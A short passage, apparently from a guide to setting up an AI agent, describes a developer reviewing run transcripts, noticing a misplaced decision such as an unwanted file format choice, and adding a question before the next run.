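The developer will sometimes put a decision in the wrong row, and they are most likely to find out from the transcript. If they see three mornings in a row that the agent has chosen a file format they don't want, they can add a question about it before the next run.
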